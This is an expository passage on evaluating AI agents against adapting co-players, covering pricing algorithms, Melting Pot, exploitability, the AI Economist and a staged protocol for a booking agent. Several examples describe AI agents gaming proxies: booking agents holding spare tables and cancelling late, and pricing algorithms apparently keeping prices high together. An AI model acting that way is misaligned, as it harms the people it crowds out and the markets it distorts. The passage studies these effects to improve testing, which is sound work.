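Isolating the effect of adaptation requires two sets of trials that differ only in whether the co-players have adapted to the tested agent. The experiment with re-matched Q-learners comes closest to this, because the same frozen programs charged much more with the partners they had trained with than with new ones. For language models, the best evidence is that prices rose when researchers implanted a fear of price wars and fell when they hid the competitor's price. These two language-model results show that sellers' reactions to each other matter, but neither comes from testing the same model against both a competitor that adapts and one that has stopped adapting.

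Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is consistent with algorithms learning to keep prices high together. But a firm could also raise its markup by using AI to estimate more accurately what customers will pay, even if its competitors never reacted. Comparing markets where one firm adopted AI pricing with similar markets where every firm did would help separate these explanations.

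## Can a test with adapting co-players predict deployment?

Trivedi and colleagues propose replacing static tests with dynamic ones, in which the co-players change their policies in response to the agent under test. The score then includes the effect of those changes. But the test's designers have to choose how the co-players adapt, and people and programs in deployment may adapt differently.

The opening example is an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI systems that reserve restaurant tables for their users learn to make extra bookings that nobody will use, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people are unable to dine, although each system did what its objective required.

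### What a dynamic test has to specify

Trivedi and colleagues require co-players that adapt strategically rather than at random. The tester therefore has to choose which policies the co-players can adopt and how they update their policies, and check these choices against behaviour in deployment. For example, a simulated restaurant that can only overbook may produce a different result from one that can also ask for deposits.

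The tester must also decide how deeply the co-players reason about the agent. A simple restaurant reacts to the missed bookings it has seen. A more sophisticated one expects the booking agent to respond to overbooking by making even more bookings, and prepares for that.

A test score should also be reported with the equilibrium it assumes, including which side leads. If the agent stays fixed while the restaurants fully adjust to it, the agent leads. If its developer retrains it so quickly that the restaurants plan around its reactions, the restaurants lead. Which side leads can change the score, since the bank whose applicants inflated their credit scores did better when the applicants led.

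Finally, testers need scores they can compare across runs, agents and groups of co-players. Co-players adapt differently to each candidate, so no two candidates face quite the same test. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every candidate co-players with the same starting policies, learning rule and amount of training.

Trivedi and colleagues found no existing approach that meets all these requirements. Reid and colleagues also list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

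### Unfamiliar co-players that do not learn

Earlier tests replaced familiar co-players with unfamiliar ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error. Developers can train their agents in each game's physical world, such as an orchard that dies if players pick every apple, but not with the "background population", a set of agents that the researchers trained and held back for the test.

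Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has three modes. In visitor mode, a few of the tested agents join a larger background population. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same policy, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In Braess's network, visitor mode would show the first driver's gain, and universalisation mode would show everyone's loss.

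Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar co-players than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Testing with unfamiliar co-players is therefore still necessary after changing the objective.

Trivedi and colleagues list Melting Pot among methods with co-evolving simulated actors, but the 2021 version still tests agents against fixed co-players. The members of its background population react during a game, but their policies never change.

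*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 contest that applied the approach to language models. Entrants wrote only the software around the model, so nobody could win by using a stronger one. Their agents haggled over prices, chose a pub with friends and took part in labour disputes. The organisers designed the co-players by hand to imitate human habits, such as stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperate. They ranked the agents in unseen scenarios, then had the top five play each other. Agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

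Hand-written co-players can be unconvincing. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that builds games to draw out particular behaviours from language models. Human reviewers judged 13 of 30 episodes realistic when opponents followed a complete script, and 29 of 30 when a language model controlled the opponents except at certain programmed moments. But a reviewer who finds an exchange plausible cannot tell whether real opponents would behave that way after months of dealing with the agent.

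### Training a responder against the candidate

A tester can instead freeze the candidate and train a co-player against it. The co-player tries many policies, keeps those that raise its own reward, and approaches a best response. The tester then measures how the candidate performs against the trained co-player.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the result gives the candidate's exploitability:

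$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\rho} u(\pi, \rho)$$

Here u(π, ρ) is the average score of candidate π against opponent ρ, and v is the score that a perfect player can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a candidate plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a fixed opponent that plays each move with equal probability, it averages 0, as every policy does. A trained responder learns to play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The candidate then averages −0.25, so its exploitability is 0.25.

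If training stops before the responder finds its best policy, the estimate will be too low. A low estimate may mean that the candidate is robust or that the responder is weak. Testers can guard against a weak responder by training several with different methods. This kind of training exposed the weakness of the two-player Diplomacy agent.

Exploitability measures the worst an opponent could do, which is too pessimistic when the players' interests partly align. The petrol station owner, for example, gained from her rival's best response. For most deployments, the tester should give the responder the real co-player's goal and report the candidate's score against that responder.

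Exploitability can also show whether the responders have finished adapting. Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, simulate a government that leads and a large population of households that follow. They hold the government's policy fixed while the households train, then update it, and repeat. They use exploitability to measure how far each side's policy is from its best response. If households could still gain a lot by changing their behaviour, the government's score was measured before they had finished adapting.

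### Solving a table of strategies

Training one responder shows how one co-player would react to one candidate, but several companies may be choosing between strategies at once. Empirical game-theoretic analysis looks for an equilibrium among their choices. The tester lists some strategies, simulates every combination many times, and solves the table of average scores as a game. Lanctot and colleagues built their 2017 training method around this idea.

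In this invented example, two companies have agents that book restaurant tables. The table below gives the percentage of a company's users who get a meal.

| Company's strategy | Rival makes one booking | Rival holds several tables | Rival waits for cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one booking | 80 | 60 | 66 |
| Hold several tables | 90 | 65 | 68 |
| Wait for cancellations | 74 | 75 | 70 |

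Suppose the tester starts with only the first two strategies. Holding several tables is better whatever the rival does, so both companies do it and 65 per cent of their users eat. The tester then trains a new agent against a rival that holds several tables, and the agent learns to wait for cancellations. Once the tester adds this strategy to the other two, the only equilibrium is for both companies to wait, and 70 per cent of users eat. The tester can keep adding trained strategies until training finds nothing better.

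A leaderboard based on the average across the three columns would instead rank holding several tables first, with 74.3 compared with 73 for waiting. But a company would abandon that strategy once its rival had learned to wait.

The solution covers only the strategies in the table, and adding one can overturn it. The table also grows quickly. For n interchangeable players and k strategies, the number of combinations is

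$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

If the players are interchangeable, the table has 6 combinations of strategies for two players and three strategies, but 92,378 for ten players and ten strategies, and the tester has to simulate each combination many times. If the table has several equilibria, finding them does not show which one the companies will reach.

### Recorded markets and simulated ones

A firm can test a trading program by replaying a past day's orders, which arrive at their recorded times whatever the program does. In an interactive simulation, simulated traders replace the recording and can react to the program's orders.

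Suppose the program has to buy 10,000 shares and splits the purchase into ten orders of 1,000. In the recording, sellers offer at least 1,000 shares at £10.00 each time, so the purchase costs £100,000 in the replay. In the simulation, sellers notice the steady buying and raise the price by a penny after each order. The program pays from £10.00 to £10.09 a share, or £100,450 in total. The extra £450 comes entirely from the sellers' reaction, which the replay leaves out.

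Replay keeps all the detail of real behaviour and is adequate if the program trades too little for anyone to notice. An interactive simulation includes reactions, but the designer has to specify them. Designers can check the simulation by running it without the program and comparing the result with the recording. This check is weak because sellers who would raise the price by a penny and sellers who would raise it by five pence behave identically on a day with no large buyer. To tell them apart, the firm needs records of days when somebody placed large orders.

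Trivedi and colleagues describe a related method for other live systems. It reweights logged interactions to estimate how a different policy would have performed. They consider extending it to strategic co-players an open problem.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used adapting co-players to both design and test a tax policy. Its simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Some are much better builders than others. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, an AI planner sets the tax rate for every income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally.

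The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. Workers try to raise their own utility, which increases with after-tax income and decreases with work. The planner tries to raise social welfare, for example the product of equality and productivity. Training both at once is unstable because every tax change alters the workers' rewards. Training therefore began without taxes, then exposed the workers to highly random taxes so that they learned to respond to many tax schedules. The planner began to optimise only after this, while the workers kept learning.

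The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. The formula is optimal in a simple economy where 100 workers each make one decision and do not affect each other, so this economy was a useful check on the planner, which found nearly the same taxes.

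In the building economy, the planner beat the Saez tax. With four workers in an open landscape, it gained 8 per cent on a measure of total utility that gives more weight to people on low incomes, and 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The researchers had given the Saez formula the elasticity that worked best in the simulation, so a poor estimate of elasticity does not explain the difference.

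Zheng and colleagues also found that such an estimate would have been poor. A standard regression on the workers' taxes and incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of about 3. A simple version of the formula sets the top tax rate at 1/(1 + ae), where e is the elasticity and a describes how quickly very high incomes become rarer. If a is 2, the top rate is 36 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 14 per cent with an elasticity of 3. They attribute much of the mismatch to interactions between workers. When the best builder faces a higher tax, she buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers earn less even though their own tax rate has not changed.

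Zheng and colleagues claim that the Lucas critique does not apply to their method, because the workers adapt along with the policy. This is true within the simulation. The workers even learned to pay less tax by moving income from one year to another, which nobody had programmed them to do.

But Lucas wanted to predict how real people would respond. The AI Economist replaces fixed decision rules with assumptions about what workers want, what they can do and how they learn. Lucas's own remedy needs similar assumptions, but he wanted economists to estimate them, whereas Zheng and colleagues leave calibration against real data to future work. Their simulated workers are rational and cannot emigrate, vote or hire an accountant, while a real taxpayer might do any of these or fail to notice that a rate had changed. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for use as real policy.

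The margin over the Saez tax was also measured in the economy where the planner trained. In a different simulated economy, Mi and colleagues' method outperformed both the AI Economist and the Saez tax. Their method may be better in general, or it may just suit that economy. A win in one simulation is weak evidence of how a method will perform in another, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform in a real country.

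### Changing the share of adopters in the field

Field experiments avoid the need to simulate people, but a small trial may give them nothing to adapt to. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives an example from Heckman and others. A trial that offers tuition subsidies to a few school leavers measures how many more enrol at today's graduate wages. If everyone received the subsidy, more graduates would compete for the same jobs, their wage advantage would shrink, and fewer people would enrol than the trial predicted. In one analysis, ignoring the fall in the wage advantage made the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

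Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as towns, to different policies or levels of uptake, as the French job-placement trial did. It works if people in different clusters barely affect each other, but it leaves a small sample. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* adds that a highly connected market may have no suitable clusters.

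Wager and Xu propose an alternative for platforms such as ride-hailing services. Suppose the number of active drivers rises by η per cent when expected income per driver rises by 1 per cent, and drivers share a fixed number of rides. If the platform raises one driver's pay per ride by 1 per cent, his expected income rises by 1 per cent. If it raises everyone's pay, more drivers turn out and each gets fewer rides. When the number of drivers rises by x per cent, income per driver rises by only about 1 − x per cent, so

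$$x = \eta(1 - x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}$$

With η = 1, a trial on a few drivers would predict that raising pay by 10 per cent would increase the number of drivers working by 10 per cent, but the true increase is about 5 per cent.

To find η, the platform randomly raises some drivers' pay by a small amount and lowers others' by the same amount. The total number of drivers barely changes, so all of them face the same chance of a ride, and the platform can calculate η from the difference in turnout between the groups. It then uses a model of how drivers share the rides to estimate the effect of changing everyone's pay, adjusts pay slightly in the profitable direction, and repeats the process. In a simulation that began with a payment of 30, the method quickly settled near the best payment, about 17.

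The platform could instead change everyone's pay from day to day, but rain might affect profits more than the change in pay does, and trying bad pay rates is expensive. Small changes to individual drivers' pay avoid both problems, but they require the strong assumption that drivers affect each other only through the total supply of drivers and that each driver takes this total as given. Drivers who log off together to push up fares would violate this assumption.

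Marketplaces can also randomise buyers and sellers at the same time. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) describes an experiment in which one group of sellers deals with a random mixture of treated and untreated buyers. Comparing different types of buyer–seller pair can then separate the treatment's direct effect from its effects through the market.

All these experiments have to run long enough for people to adapt. In the first week, the old test against fixed co-players may still predict the results.

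### A worked protocol

A developer can combine these methods. Suppose a company has a new booking agent that holds several tables for each user and cancels the spare ones late. The proxy is the share of its users' requests that restaurants confirm. The true objective is the number of people in the town who get a table. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the proxy and the true outcome with the current agent.
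2. Give the new agent to ten simulated users while restaurants and rival agents keep their old policies.
3. Keep the same ten users, but train the restaurants and rival agents specifically against the new agent.
4. Raise uptake to 1, 10, 50 and 100 per cent. At each level, let the others learn from the whole town's bookings until their policies stop changing.
5. After every stage, check whether the proxy and the true outcome have both improved on the current agent's results.

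The numbers below are invented, for a town where 10,000 people want a table.

| Stage | Users of the new agent | Requests confirmed | People with a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 0 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Fixed co-players | 10 | 95% | 8,001 |
| Trained responders | 10 | 85% | 8,000 |
| 1 per cent adoption | 100 | 94% | 8,008 |
| 10 per cent adoption | 1,000 | 92% | 8,020 |
| 50 per cent adoption | 5,000 | 88% | 7,600 |
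| 100 per cent adoption | 10,000 | 84% | 6,900 |

The fixed test shows an improvement on both measures. Against trained responders, the proxy still rises but the true outcome does not, because restaurants have learned to recognise the agent and refuse some of its bookings. At 1 per cent adoption, the agent is too rare for restaurants to bother refusing it, so its results recover. Both measures are still good at 10 per cent. By 50 per cent, restaurants are overbooking, and some people with confirmed bookings find no table while other tables stay empty. The proxy remains above 80 per cent even when everyone uses the agent, so a developer who watched only confirmations would miss the harm.

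The company should then test adoption levels between 10 and 50 per cent to find where the true outcome starts to fall. It can also repeat the 50 per cent stage with the restaurants' policies held fixed. If 7,900 people got a table in that test, adoption alone would account for 100 of the 400 lost places and the restaurants' response for the other 300. A deposit that discourages spare bookings would address both causes, while a better forecast of cancellations might address only the restaurants' response.

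Chance variation can easily hide small differences, such as one extra person with a table. The company should run both agents on the same simulated evenings and average the results over many evenings. It should also repeat the later stages from different starting policies, in case the town has more than one equilibrium.

A staged release can then test the simulation. If real towns at 10 per cent adoption differ greatly from the prediction, the company has little reason to trust the prediction for 50 per cent. A good match at 10 per cent is less informative, because restaurants may start overbooking only when missed bookings become common.

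### Assuming a reaction or assuming none

The main objection to dynamic tests is that the way the test population adapts is an untested assumption. The restaurants in the protocol learn by whatever rule the company gave them, so if real restaurants ask for deposits instead of overbooking, the predicted loss may never occur. Supporters reply that testing against a fixed population requires a stronger assumption, that nobody will react at all.

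The reply is correct about the assumption, but assuming a reaction can still be less accurate than assuming none. Let R be the true effect of others' reactions on the outcome and R̂ the effect in the simulation. If both tests measure the direct effect correctly, the fixed test is wrong by |R| and the dynamic test by |R̂ − R|. The dynamic test is closer only if R̂ has the same sign as R and is less than twice as large. Suppose 300 people really lose a table because of restaurants' reactions, so the fixed test is off by 300. A simulation that predicts 500 is off by only 200, but one that predicts 700 is off by 400.

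Including adaptation in a test can make its predictions better or worse. In the French job-placement trial, even a rough allowance for displacement would have improved on an estimate that ignored it. In Mexico, families' decision rules seem to have changed so little that a model that assumed a strong reaction could easily have been less accurate than one that assumed none. Another reason for caution is that, in the pricing experiments, a tester who picked one learning algorithm to represent all future competitors could have predicted either high or competitive prices, depending on the algorithm.

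Testers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of responder, such as slow and fast learners, language models, and people. Trivedi and colleagues describe tests in which human participants return for several sessions, with time in between to change their habits. They question whether the participants and intervals would resemble those in deployment, and they raise similar doubts about every other method they list. If very different responders all turn a gain into a loss, developers should take the warning seriously, although the responders may share a mistake. If some produce a gain and others a loss, the decision depends on how co-players in deployment would react, which nobody has measured. The developer should then measure that reaction in a few towns before releasing the agent everywhere.
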